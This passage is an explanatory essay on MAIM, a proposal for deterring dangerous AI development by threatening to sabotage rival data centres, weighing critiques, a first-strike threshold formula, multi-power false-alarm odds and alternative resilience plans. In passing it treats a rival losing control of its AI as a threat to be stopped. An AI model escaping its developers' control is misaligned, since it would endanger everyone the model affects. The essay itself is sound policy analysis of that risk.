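Mazarr says MAIM reverses the logic of Cold War deterrence. Each superpower refrained from attacking because it could not destroy the other's weapons before they were used in retaliation, whereas MAIM depends on striking first. Hendrycks and Khoja accept that difference and instead compare their scheme to American action against Iran's nuclear programme. They add that sabotage need not be traceable, because a developer that expects interference may hold back without knowing who would be responsible.

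Making sabotage untraceable conflicts with another part of the plan, which calls for early, limited attacks to warn a rival that it has crossed a line. The rival can't understand that warning unless it knows who sent it. If it doesn't know, it could also retaliate against the wrong country. The two governments could use an incident channel to ask each other about an attack, but the saboteur could deny responsibility.

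*Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk* (2025) puts the contrast with nuclear weapons in mathematical terms. If a first strike succeeds with probability π, costs I to launch and brings destruction D if it fails, it is worthwhile only if the prize is greater than

V* = [I + (1 − π)D] ÷ π

If π is 10%, I is 1 and D is 100, the prize must be above 910 for war to be worthwhile. Doubling D to 200 raises this threshold to 1,810, so a more destructive war is easier to deter. In the paper's model of an AI race, the threshold for deploying the AI does not depend on D. Waiting does not remove the danger, just as a one-sided pause does not. MAIM is meant to restore a penalty that a state can avoid by waiting, but losing a data centre is a much smaller penalty than losing a city.

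### Earlier red lines and plans for resilience

In September 2025 Hendrycks and Khoja made a more modest case for MAIM than the comparison with nuclear deterrence suggests. They argued that even if MAIM did not prevent superintelligence, it could usefully steer developers away from the riskiest methods and delay a crisis for some years until states had better verification. They also said that states would not escape conflict by avoiding MAIM, because governments with poor information would still be tempted to attack.

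MIRI would keep deterrence but move the red line much earlier, to making advanced chips or concentrating them in data centres. Inspectors could see those activities more easily, and there would be more time to respond. But such a line would also restrict a great deal of harmless AI.

Mazarr proposes nearly the opposite, a "Resilient Equilibrium" in which the United States and China promise not to attack each other's AI projects. Each would keep up with the other in AI, improve its intelligence gathering, and protect or disperse its data centres. *The AGI Rideout Strategy for Reducing Strategic Risk and Promoting Stability* (Frelinger and Mueller, 2026) also favours resilience over racing or restricting progress. *Demonstrating Restraint* (2026) suggests that the United States could reduce the risk of war by convincing adversaries that it would not use powerful AI to trample them.

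These plans cannot simply be added to MAIM, because MAIM requires data centres to stay vulnerable. Strong protection makes sabotage less tempting but lets a developer continue a dangerous project, while weak protection exposes the project to rivals and to thieves who could release or misuse the model. Mazarr's plan is safer if AI improves gradually, as he expects, but it offers no way to stop a rival that is about to lose control of its AI.

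### More than two powers

The scheme becomes less stable as more states join. With two powers there are two cases of one state watching another, with three there are six, and with four there are 12. If each case independently had a 10% chance of producing a false alarm in a year, the chance of at least one false alarm would be 19% with two powers, 47% with three and 72% with four. A state whose data centre failed would also have more rivals to suspect of sabotage.

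Russia is the obvious third power besides the United States and China. Delaney thinks it may have more reason than China to sabotage American AI, because it cannot compete by building its own. Hendrycks and Khoja accept that a country with a weak AI programme might prefer outright war if it lost hope of disrupting or stealing its rivals' models. An agreement between the United States and China to advance slowly together would not reassure Russia, because either of them could subjugate it.

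Russia's case shows that a state can take part in MAIM without nearly matching its rivals in AI, as long as it roughly matches their ability to spy and do damage. But a large lead in AI could destroy that equality, because the leading state could use its models to find spies and block cyberattacks. Mazarr points out that a side that reached superintelligence before its rival attacked could prevent the attack, which gives both sides a reason to hurry.

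Mutual Assured AI Malfunction (MAIM) doesn't need a dominant coalition, and would fail if one pulled far enough ahead. Each side must be able to see what the other is building and credibly threaten to sabotage it, and the leader's head start must be too short to protect it. The present American lead may be short enough. But the United States has far more computing power, so it could more easily move its work to other data centres after an exchange of sabotage. This probably makes China's threat weaker than America's.
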